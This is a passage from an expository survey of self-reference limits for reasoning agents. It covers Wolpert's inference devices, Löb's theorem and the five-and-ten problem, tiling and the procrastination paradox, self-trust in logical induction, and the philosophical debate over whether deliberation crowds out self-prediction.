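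Wolpert also considers a stronger relation, in which one device can force another into any setup and then infer its answer. This is roughly what happens when one computer emulates another. Two devices can't do this to each other. If they could, then for any setup a of the first device, the second would have a setup b that forces the first into a and makes their answers differ. The first would also have a setup c that forces the second into b and makes their answers agree. Putting the first device in setup c would then make the answers both agree and differ, which is impossible.

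Wolpert's probabilistic version limits how accurate two devices can be about each other. A device's score is twice its chance of being right, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and always being right scores 1. If each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently, his formula implies that the product of the two scores is at most 1/4. Both devices can be right three-quarters of the time, but they can't both do better than that. In the table above, the first device scores 1 and the second scores 0. A device also scores 0 on its own conclusion, because it is always right about one of the two questions and always wrong about the other.

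### Building the contrary program in a laboratory

Wani and colleagues designed an experiment to carry out the contrary program with a single photon. They work with quantum control, in which computers steer quantum devices in real time. The controller runs a predictor on a description of the current experiment to forecast which of two detectors will click. It then sets an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and recombines it, to send the photon to the other detector. The first detector clicks with probability cos²(φ/2), where φ is the phase difference between the paths, so setting φ to 0 sends the photon to the first detector and setting it to π sends it to the second.

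The photon has to arrive after the controller has finished. Wani and colleagues cite an existing control system that takes 446 nanoseconds to process a measurement and respond. If the predictor were equally fast, the photon would need to travel through about 90 metres of optical fibre to arrive late enough.

They also calculate how often imperfect equipment would spoil the result. If the contrast between the interferometer's bright and dark outputs is 98% of its ideal value and the phase is off by at most 0.1 radians, then by their calculation at most 1.25% of photons reach the wrong detector, plus a small addition for stray clicks.

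Wani and colleagues did not run the experiment, and they acknowledge that the contradiction doesn't come from quantum mechanics. An ordinary computer attached to a lamp could produce it too. Their contribution is to show that the contrary program needs only modest resources. If the predictor's running time is polynomial in the length of its code, so are the time and memory the contrary program needs.

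The recursion theorem and the reversal of the forecast are well established. But the proof also requires that the text the controller gives the predictor describe the whole experiment, which Wani and colleagues state without deriving. In their detailed construction, the text describes the part that computes the bit, but the experiment also records a copy of the predictor's code. Their time budget also gives the controller fewer steps to write out a circuit than the circuit has operations. Both problems look repairable, because a program that has its own code can produce a short description of any experiment built from that code and could give the predictor that description instead.

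The main assumption is that the laboratory controller can access the description of the experiment while it is running and use the forecast to change the result. Wani and colleagues say that current hardware can support this but doesn't do so by default. Existing quantum error-correction systems respond to measurements without analyzing their own programs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Wani and colleagues recommend blocking the connection wherever someone needs a guarantee that the predictor is right, a design they call "Gödel-safe". A controller could still respond to its sensors and analyze its own program to prepare for later runs, but it couldn't adjust its current run after inspecting its own schedule or workload. Blocking the connection removes the contradiction, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictor will be right or finish in time.

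### A regress of self-awareness

Brcic and Yampolskiy argue for a limit on self-awareness without using a contrary program. They define an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a predictive model of it. They assume that the agent has limited resources and that every process uses at least a minimum amount of them. They also assume that information takes time to travel, that awareness can lag behind a process by only a limited time, and that a diagram of arrows can show which processes are aware of which.

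The first claim is that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so the process would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. This would take infinite resources.

The regress follows only if each level of awareness needs its own separate model. Quining shows that one finite description can cover a whole program, including the part that produces the description. A model also doesn't have to be detailed to cover itself. A process that predicts "every process in this machine will stop when the power fails" is also predicting that it will stop. Brcic and Yampolskiy could require a separate model for every level, but this would be a further assumption about awareness.

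Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem is that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. Their argument is sound if awareness never runs in a circle. The agent has finitely many processes, so any chain of processes monitoring other processes must end with one that nothing monitors. But if two processes monitored each other, the chain would not have to end. They handle this case by treating a connected group of processes as one large process and applying their first claim to it, so here the theorem depends on the regress.

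They call their proof a sketch and leave open whether awareness can run in a circle. Wolpert shows that three inference devices can each infer the next in a circle, as long as nobody can choose all three setups independently. Inference in his sense is not the same as awareness, but his example shows that such a circle is not in itself contradictory.

Even if monitoring never runs in a circle, the argument shows only that some process goes unmonitored at any given time, not that there is a process the agent could never monitor. An agent with a hundred processes might monitor a different one each day and cover them all in a hundred days.

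### Forecasting how far one can forecast

Ganguly (2025) claims in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an agent can't in general work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The argument concerns chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly assumes that an initial error of ε grows to at least Cεe^(λt) after time t, where C and λ are positive constants. If the agent can tolerate an error of at most δ, its predictions fail by time T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)).

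For example, let C be 1 and λ be 1 per day. An agent that starts with an error of 0.001 and tolerates an error of 0.1 can predict at most 4.6 days ahead. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only 2.3 days. This limit comes from the environment and the precision of the measurements, and would apply equally to an agent outside the system.

Ganguly then claims that finding the exact horizon is as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever finish. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem. Proving Ganguly's claim would require a method for turning any program into an environment where knowing how far ahead the agent could predict would reveal whether the program finishes, and Ganguly doesn't give one.

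The formula for T also makes the claim doubtful for environments whose constants the agent knows. The error must exceed the tolerance δ by time T, so an agent that wants to know when its prediction from a given starting point fails has only finitely many steps to check. It can run the environment's equations alongside its own predictor and stop when the two differ by more than δ. The agent may lack the precision to do this, but the search has a known end, unlike running a program to see whether it halts. The general claim might still hold for arbitrary environments, where the agent doesn't know the constants, but that would need a separate proof.

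Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But such a system may still be able to prove how large its prediction errors will be.

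## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about itself by proof

Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a sufficiently strong formal system can prove the claim "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This limit holds even though such claims look harmless, since nobody would use a formal system without believing its proofs.

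Writing □X for "X is provable in the system", Demski and Garrabrant state the theorem as

□(□P → P) → □P.

To get Gödel's theorem from this, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the statement that the system does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words, that it is consistent. If the system proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

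The proof uses a sentence L, "If this sentence is provable, then P", which we can construct by quining. Suppose the system has already proved □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable.
2. Then "if L is provable, then P" is also provable, because that is what L means.
3. "L is provable" is provable too, since the system can check the proof of L.
4. Combining these two results gives a proof of P.
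5. Since □P → P, P is true.

Steps 1 to 5 show that if L is provable, then P is true. This conclusion is L itself, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, so P is true.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three principles about provability that this reasoning uses. If the system proves both "if A, then B" and A, it proves B. If it proves A, it proves that A is provable. It can also prove, as a general fact, that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

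Löb's theorem also implies that the sentence "This sentence is provable" is provable and therefore true. If we call the sentence P, then P is equivalent to □P, so □P → P holds trivially and the theorem gives a proof of P. Without the theorem, it would seem possible for P to be either provable and true or unprovable and false, much as either map is correct when the builders follow the surveyor's map. This matters when an agent's action depends on what it can prove about that action.

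### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as programs A and U, which refer to each other by quining. The universe pays whatever the agent takes:

- If A outputs 10, output 10.
- If A outputs 5, output 5.

The agent chooses by looking for proofs:

1. For a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form "If A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
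2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof that five dollars is the better choice and takes the five, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten by default.

To see why, let P be the sentence "If A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". In ordinary logic, an "if-then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A doesn't output 10, every sentence of the form "If A outputs 10, then X" is true.

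| A outputs | U outputs | "If A outputs 5, then U outputs 5" | "If A outputs 10, then U outputs 0" | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | True | True | True |
| 10 | 10 | True | False | False |

P is therefore true exactly when the agent takes the five. If the search finds a proof of P, in which x is 5 and y is 0, the second line of the agent's program makes it output 5, so P is true. This argument depends only on what the two programs say, so the formal system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the five.

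Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof", although every step is valid. More time to think doesn't help the agent, because a longer search lets it find the proof.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses two meanings of "the agent proves P", that a proof exists and that the agent's search finds it. Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but the agent stops searching after a fixed time. If the only proofs of P were too long to find, the agent would take the ten. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) addresses this gap with a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources. Roughly, the length of the proof grows much more slowly than the search limit, so the proof fits within the limit once the limit is high enough.

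The same objector describes an agent that waits for a proof of one arbitrary sentence, so it either takes the five or runs forever. That objection does not apply to Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which considers nine combinations of payoffs and has a default action if its proof search fails.

### Defaults and the order of search

The agent can't equally well prove the reverse, that taking the ten pays 10 and taking the five pays 0, because its program treats the two proofs differently. It makes the agent take the five if it finds a proof that favors the five, but does nothing with a proof that favors the ten. If we swapped the roles of the two actions, the agent would take the ten, possibly because of an equally spurious proof that the five was worthless.

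A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found that either action was better. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the ten in this simple universe, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and barely get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. Suppose U must finish a long calculation before paying out the ten dollars. A legitimate proof has to establish the result of that calculation, but a spurious one can skip it by showing that the agent won't take the ten.

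*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* imagines an agent that checks an enormous list of numbers in order to see whether each one encodes a proof. The agent will probably reach the right proof first in a simple case, but this becomes less likely as the universe gets more complicated.

Someone else could also choose which proof the agent sees first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem of spurious proofs, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it works out the problem for itself. A malicious supplier can give it a valid proof that a bad action is best. Checking the proof for mistakes doesn't protect the agent, because its policy of accepting the proof makes the proof valid.

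### Why uncertainty often does not help

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. To judge an action, it usually calculates the probability of each outcome given that action, which means dividing by the probability that it takes the action. If it is certain that it will take the five, the probability of taking the ten is 0, so the calculation for the ten gives 0/0.

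Demski and Garrabrant argue that the spurious proof often remains a problem even when an agent is uncertain what it will do. They are answering the common objection that no agent can be completely certain of its actions, since its hardware might fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does. A small chance of each action makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be unreasonable.

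In one example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The left path is worth 5. The right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent but −100 to a damaged one, because damaged circuits lead to disasters. The agent calculates an expected value of −100 given that it goes right, so it goes left. This estimate is accurate because only damaged agents go right, but healthy agents avoid the right path only because they make this calculation. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally can teach it better estimates, as long as it can't predict when this will happen.

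### What the five-dollar agent knows about itself

The agent that takes the five is right about itself, since it proves that it will take the five and then does. P is also true under the logical meaning of "if–then". The agent goes wrong by treating "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0" as information about what it would get by taking the ten, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten.

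A Cartesian frame for the same choice would have one column and two rows, with five dollars in one row and ten in the other. Each row shows what the agent would get by choosing it, even if the agent chooses the other, and this is the information the agent needs. We can fill in the table because we stand outside the problem and can imagine putting a different agent into it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can't do this from inside, where its functional relationship with its environment "isn't an observable fact".

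People seem to manage without a formal solution. Someone who knows she will take the ten might think she would take the five only if she were blind. This prediction is strange but harmless, because it still counts against taking the five. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people do something here that nobody yet understands.

This failure comes mainly from how the agent uses its self-knowledge, though having that knowledge also contributes. Alexei, who never reasons about his own program, could not find a spurious proof about it.

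Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to good results, such as the cooperation in Critch's title. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program can find the proof it needs, so both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, and with a long enough search they do cooperate. This reasoning is as circular as in the five-and-ten problem, but here each program only has to predict the other's action correctly and doesn't have to evaluate an action it won't take.

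### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that makes plans usually has to rely on reasoning it hasn't done yet. A driver might plan her route through an unfamiliar city without planning each turn of the wheel, because she trusts herself to work out the details later. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "Vingean reflection" for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. An embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment, so the same problem arises whether the agent waits until tomorrow, rewrites its own program or builds a successor.

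Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking every proof in advance, the agent has to prove "if my successor proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". If both use the same formal system, this statement is □P → P, where P is "the action is safe" and □P is "P is provable in that system". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". This is a problem for delegation, because agents delegate precisely because they don't know all the answers yet.

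The agent's designers might try to solve this by adding an axiom. Suppose the agent's system, T, is sound, meaning everything it proves is true. The designers can add "T is sound", which is true and causes no contradiction. But the agent now uses a stronger system, T plus the axiom, and the axiom covers only T. The designers could use quining to write an axiom that covers the new system, such as "The system that includes this axiom is sound." The new system could then prove □P → P for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, it could prove every sentence, including false ones, so the axiom would be false.

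This limits what the agent can know about itself by proof, and it resembles the surveyor's problem. The agent can accurately describe the system it used before, but adding that description to the system changes what the agent has to describe. Anyone with a stronger system can prove that T is sound, just as an observer can predict the contrary program by reversing the forecast.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the obstacle also makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves, as L does. Read □P as "the agent knows P". These logics assume that whatever the agent knows is true, which gives □P → P for every P. They also assume that the agent knows the principles of the logic, including that one. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every P, so every P is true and the logic is inconsistent.

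Replacing knowledge with belief doesn't avoid the problem, even though beliefs can be false. The standard logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction. But if the agent also believes this about itself, then by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid the problem and are intended to give a defensible picture of human knowledge and belief. Any such logic must restrict self-trust, self-referring sentences or one of the principles behind Löb's theorem.

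### Trust in ever weaker systems

An agent can still prove that a weaker system is sound. Let S0 be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let S1 be S0 plus axioms stating that S0 is sound, S2 be S1 plus axioms stating that S1 is sound, and so on. An agent that uses S3 can approve a successor that uses S2, which can approve one that uses S1, which can approve one that uses S0, but that last agent can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

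Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the chain of successors. A system that combined all the levels could prove any one of them sound, so an agent using it could build a successor at level one million. But that successor, and each one after it, would have to choose a lower level for the next.

Below these levels, an agent can still trust parts of its own system. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* mentions that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Each finite set needs a separate proof, and no single proof covers them all, so ZFC does not prove its own consistency this way, even though every proof uses only finitely many axioms.

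Each generation of a self-improving agent may have faster hardware and better search methods, but it can justify less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called the problem of avoiding this loss "tiling", because they wanted to design an agent that would approve copies of itself indefinitely, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes agents based on an infinite sequence of systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on, each of which proves that the next one is sound. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and the agents' power to prove things never falls below the level set at the start. No system in the sequence proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't make the systems inconsistent.

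### The procrastination paradox

However, Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the systems in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence are unsound. They are consistent, but they prove some false sentences.

We can see how this happens by supposing that somebody has to press a button, and that it doesn't matter when. There is one agent for each day, and the agent on day n uses system Tn. It presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. It reasons about tomorrow's agent:

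- If tomorrow's agent presses the button, then a later agent presses it.
- If tomorrow's agent doesn't press it, that is because it has proved that an agent after it will. Tomorrow's system is sound, so an agent after it will press the button.

Either way, a later agent presses the button, so today's agent doesn't press it. Every agent can find this same short proof, so no agent ever presses the button, and every system in the sequence has proved something false.

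The agents never discover the mistake, because on any given day "someone will press it later" is consistent with everything that has happened so far. Yudkowsky reports in *The Procrastination Paradox* that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that this problem affects every infinite sequence of systems that extend Peano arithmetic and each prove the next one sound. Such systems have only "nonstandard models", which contain extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In these models, someone does press the button, but the number of the day is one of the extra numbers.

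Unlike the agent that takes five dollars, these agents hold false beliefs about what they and their successors will do. Each agent leaves the button alone because it predicts that a later one will press it, so nobody presses it and all the predictions are false. A deadline, such as day 100, would prevent this because the agent on that day could not leave the button to a later one.

Fallenstein describes a repair, developed with Paul Christiano, in which every system in the sequence is sound but proves only that the next one is consistent. This lets today's agent trust some kinds of conclusion that tomorrow's system proves, such as that a machine following a fixed program will never overheat. If the machine were going to overheat on day 50, tomorrow's system could also prove that, by working through the program's first 50 days, and would then be inconsistent. Today's agent has proved that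 tomorrow's system is consistent, so it can rule this out.

The same argument doesn't work for a proof that somebody will eventually press the button, because no finite calculation would show the proof to be wrong. Trust based on consistency therefore avoids the procrastination paradox, but an agent can't use it to delegate a task with no deadline.

The tiling results also cover only limited kinds of decision-making. Demski and Garrabrant say the results apply to agents such as satisficers, which look for an outcome above some threshold instead of the best one. They doubt that quantilization would tile, since an agent that picks at random from the best trusted options has no special reason to keep doing so when it improves itself.

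### Trusting one's future probabilities

Löb's theorem concerns exact proof, so an agent that settles for high probability may be able to trust itself. *Logical Induction* contains a "self-trust" theorem about how a logical inductor uses its own future probabilities. The inductor assigns a sentence a probability of at least about 0.8 today, conditional on its own probability for that sentence being above 0.8 on a later day. It therefore relies on the later probability before it has done the reasoning that produces it.

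More precisely, let q be the probability the inductor gives today to its later probability for the sentence being above p. Let r be the probability it gives today to both this and the sentence being true. Then r is at least pq, minus an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The later day and the sentences must follow a pattern that the inductor can compute efficiently. The theorem also uses a slightly blurred threshold, so a probability just above p counts only partly as being above it. This helps avoid the problems that sharp thresholds cause for sentences about the inductor's own probabilities.

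The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the error takes to become small. The guarantee is also weak when q, the probability of the condition, is small. Dividing by q shows that the inductor's conditional probability is at least p minus the error divided by q. If p is 0.8, the error is 0.01 and q is 0.5, the conditional probability is at least 0.78. If q is 0.02, the theorem guarantees just 0.3. So an inductor might not defer much to a future opinion that it would find very surprising.

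The theorem covers an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, as long as the inductor keeps following the same rules. It doesn't cover trust in a different or redesigned successor, and it doesn't specify which actions an agent should take.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that self-trust may also be possible for "heuristic estimators", which would estimate quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Suppose such an estimator sees an argument that there is another argument for X being large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X before seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody can properly test the idea without a clearer account of how such an estimator would work.

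### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Another way to study tiling is to ask when an agent would prefer to change how it makes decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she decides after seeing her card, she will show a low card and lose nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about her, so he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. So before the game, Alice would want to change herself into someone who never shows her card.

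Updateless decision theory, or UDT, tells her to do whatever she would have committed to before seeing the card, so she already keeps it hidden and has no reason to change. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved more generally that, under their assumptions, an agent using one version, UDT 1.0, never strictly prefers an action that modifies the agent to the best action that doesn't.

One of those assumptions is logical omniscience, meaning the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if such an agent knows its future self will act rationally, it can already work out what that self will do. The assumption therefore removes much of the original problem, since the hard case is trusting a future self whose reasoning the agent can't yet follow.

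*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace omniscience with learning. If the agent's estimates are imperfect, it may overrate self-modification, but by no more than the sum of a few errors. If the agent learns well enough about its rewards and about comparisons between actions, the average of these errors over time goes to zero.

But the average error can go to zero even if the errors never stop. For example, an agent that makes a serious mistake on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps, or 0.1%, and this share keeps falling. A low average does not protect the agent if one of those mistakes is an irreversible change to its own program.

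The result also depends on how the agent's choices in different situations are related. *Tiling Without Omniscience* gives an example in which one action is better than another whatever the agent does in a second situation:

| Action in this situation | Value if it does X in the other situation | Value if it does Y in the other situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the agent believes that if it chooses A in one situation, it will choose Y in the other, and that if it chooses B, it will choose X. It then values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B and misses the 0.9 it could get by choosing A and X. As in the five-and-ten problem, an agent can go wrong by using predictions of its own behavior to judge its options. The main version of the result rules this out by assuming that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no information about its choice in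 the other. The proposed ways to drop this assumption are to accept a more limited standard of success or to require the agent to explore.

The work suggests that, in one respect, an agent needs less self-knowledge than the Löbian obstacle implies. To decide whether to modify itself, the agent compares its present estimates of the available actions. It can do this without a belief about whether those estimates are accurate, so it never starts on a series of beliefs about beliefs. But it still needs good estimates to choose well.

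Demski has since moved from perfecting decision theories to studying trust between agents that learn. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the AI safety research programme MATS, he now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem doesn't cover this case, because the two inductors may learn in different ways and from different evidence.

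### Limiting what can change

An agent can also avoid some questions of trust by restricting its successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to decide whether to accept the successor's conclusions about particular actions, which is easier than giving it general permission to act. For an agent that rewrites its own program, this could mean protecting parts of the program from change.

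A reader makes a similar suggestion in a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research. The reader thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves without limit, but would prefer research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. What the system learns could become very powerful while its learning rules stayed the same. The system would not have to prove that new learning rules were sound, because it could never adopt any.

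*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) allows an agent's learning method to change but limits what it can change into. The limit is that the family of all predictors the agent could reach by modifying itself must have bounded capacity, which roughly means that it can fit only so many different patterns. A family without this limit could fit any set of past examples perfectly, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that the agent had learned to predict the next one. If the family's capacity is bounded, the agent keeps its general guarantee of being able to learn from enough data, without having to prove each new version sound.

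This protects the agent's ability to learn, but not its goals. An agent could stay within the bound and still become one that predicts the world very well but has different goals. Keeping the learning rules fixed creates a different problem, because the agent can't correct a flaw in them even after finding it.

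## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

Some decision theorists would restrict an agent's beliefs instead of its program. They hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between until it has decided. Isaac Levi summed up the thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and he and Wolfgang Spohn are its main defenders.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis that an agent can't predict a choice while making it. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probability at all. Both concern only the choice the agent is making now, so a woman deciding whether to walk to work today can still think it 70% likely that she will walk tomorrow. But the strong thesis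 also rules out probabilities for anything that depends on today's choice. If her colleague will be surprised if and only if she walks today, she can't give his surprise a probability, because it would also be the probability that she will walk.

The theorem that an agent can't observe what it controls doesn't settle the question, because Cartesian frames contain no probabilities.

### The betting argument

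Spohn and Levi start from a common way of measuring belief. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, so we take her probability of rain to be 0.45.

Suppose the woman values walking at 10 and taking the bus at 6, in the same units as her winnings, and someone offers her a bet that she will take the bus. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5 by accepting it and taking the bus. The bus is then worth 11 to her, so she accepts. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2 and the bus would be worth 8, so she refuses and walks. The price is two-thirds of the payout in both bets. Spohn concludes that her willingness to bet on her own act depends on the gain and not on the ratio of price to payout, so she has no betting rate for it.

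Levi's version uses a bet on the act she already prefers. Suppose the bet costs C and pays 4 if she walks.

| | Walk | Take the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | 14 − C | 6 − C |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 6 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. At any price below 4, her best option is to accept the bet and walk. At a price of exactly 4, this is as good as walking without the bet. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 4.
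2. Her betting rate for walking is 4/4, or 1.
3. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will walk.
4. By the weak thesis, an act that she is certain she won't do is not one of her options. Walking is therefore her only option.

The same steps eliminate every inferior option in any decision, so principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent assigns probabilities to her options.

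In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) says that an agent deciding what to do may assign probabilities to its own choices, but can't use them to calculate what its options are worth. He considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't claim that they are contradictory.

### Do probabilities have to be betting rates?

Rabinowicz first disputes the move from step 1 to step 2. The woman is willing to accept the bet and walk, but it doesn't follow that she is willing to accept the bet by itself. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might stay in his lane. If she has any doubt that she will walk after betting, she shouldn't pay 4 for a chance to win 4.

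Levi replies that this doubt cannot arise. Accepting the bet and walking is a single option fully under her control, so if she chooses it, she will do both. If she considers the bet by itself, she is no longer deciding whether to walk.

Levi seems right about this, but his answer weakens step 3. The woman would pay the full 4 because she can make sure she wins, so her payment is no evidence of how likely she thought it was, before the offer, that she would walk. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make a similar point about Frank Ramsey's theory, which defines degrees of belief by the bets a person would choose. In that theory, a bet on a present act only adds a reward to the act.

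Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but he rejects the premise that every probability must be a betting rate. When the offer of a bet changes how likely an event is, the bet is a poor measure of what the person believed before the offer.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in theory measure these beliefs. The woman agrees to a price C and a stake for a bet that she will walk, and the other party then decides whether she must buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no extra reason to walk or to take the bus. Suppose her probability of walking is 0.7 and the stake is 10. Buying the bet is then worth 7 − C to her, and selling it is worth C − 7. If she judges the agreement by the worse of these two outcomes, she accepts it only when C is 7, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits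 that people are rarely completely uncertain about what the other party will require. On his account, the difficulty of measuring such beliefs is practical.

### What a forecast of one's own act could be for

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so there is no reason to suppose they assign probabilities to their own acts.

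Rabinowicz replies that a forecast can save effort. If an option looks unattractive and the woman thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she needn't spend much time considering it. Forecasts can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In one example, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death will probably be waiting in whichever city he chooses. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes Damascus more attractive. Suppose he always thinks Death is as likely to be in Aleppo as he is to go there himself. Then he prefers Damascus whenever that probability is above 1/2 and Aleppo whenever it is below, and he stops wavering only at exactly 1/2. We couldn't describe this wavering without including his predictions of his own choice.

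James Joyce, who proved the theorem about accurate probabilities, also disputes the premise that these forecasts are useless. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), he agrees that they can't justify an act, since "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, but argues that they help cause one. As the woman comes to see walking as the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide to walk, and when she is certain, she has decided.

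On Joyce's account, beliefs about one's own decisions make themselves true, like the surveyor's map when the builders follow it. Either belief would be correct once she held it, so the evidence doesn't favor one over the other, and she can choose between them according to her preferences. Choosing a belief about the weather that way would be wishful thinking. Bob at the chasm couldn't use his preferences because he was trying to choose a belief only for its accuracy.

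### Gaps in belief

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek disputes the thesis as well as the arguments for it. He argues that if the thesis were true, people would have gaps in their beliefs every time they rationally deliberated. The probability the woman assigns to walking would vanish when she started to deliberate and reappear when she finished. On the standard Bayesian view, probabilities change only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence about what she will do.

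He adds that she usually has better evidence about her choice than anyone else, so it would be odd if onlookers could assign it a probability and she could not. Suppose she reads a file about an unnamed commuter, thinks it 70% likely that this person will walk today, and then learns that the file is about her. It seems strange that this discovery should leave her unable to assign a probability.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, dispute Hájek's premise that such gaps are abnormal. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. Saying she is still 75% confident would be misleading, because she is between two opinions. Anyone who needs time to revise a belief will have gaps like this.

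Marple's gap comes from slow thinking, which is a practical limit. Liu and Price compare it to a machine that makes decisions by unplugging its whole processor and tossing it like a coin. While the processor is in the air, the machine can't consider any evidence about how it will land. A machine with a separate coin could consider the evidence during the toss.

They argue that deliberation also produces a gap in self-knowledge that faster thinking would not remove. It comes from what the philosopher Richard Moran, following Roy Edgley, calls "transparency". If someone asks a man whether he believes it is raining, he normally considers the weather rather than his own state of mind. Similarly, if the owner of a guesthouse asks him whether he will have toast this morning, he considers whether he wants toast. If she also asks whether he expects to order toast while he is still deciding, he can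 answer only by considering again whether he wants it, though he could easily say whether he expects to order it tomorrow.

On this view, he does learn what he will do, but he learns it by deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly describes a decision as giving a person a view of their future based on reasons instead of evidence. It contrasts this with the case of a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts. They tell her they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she predicts from this that she will go.

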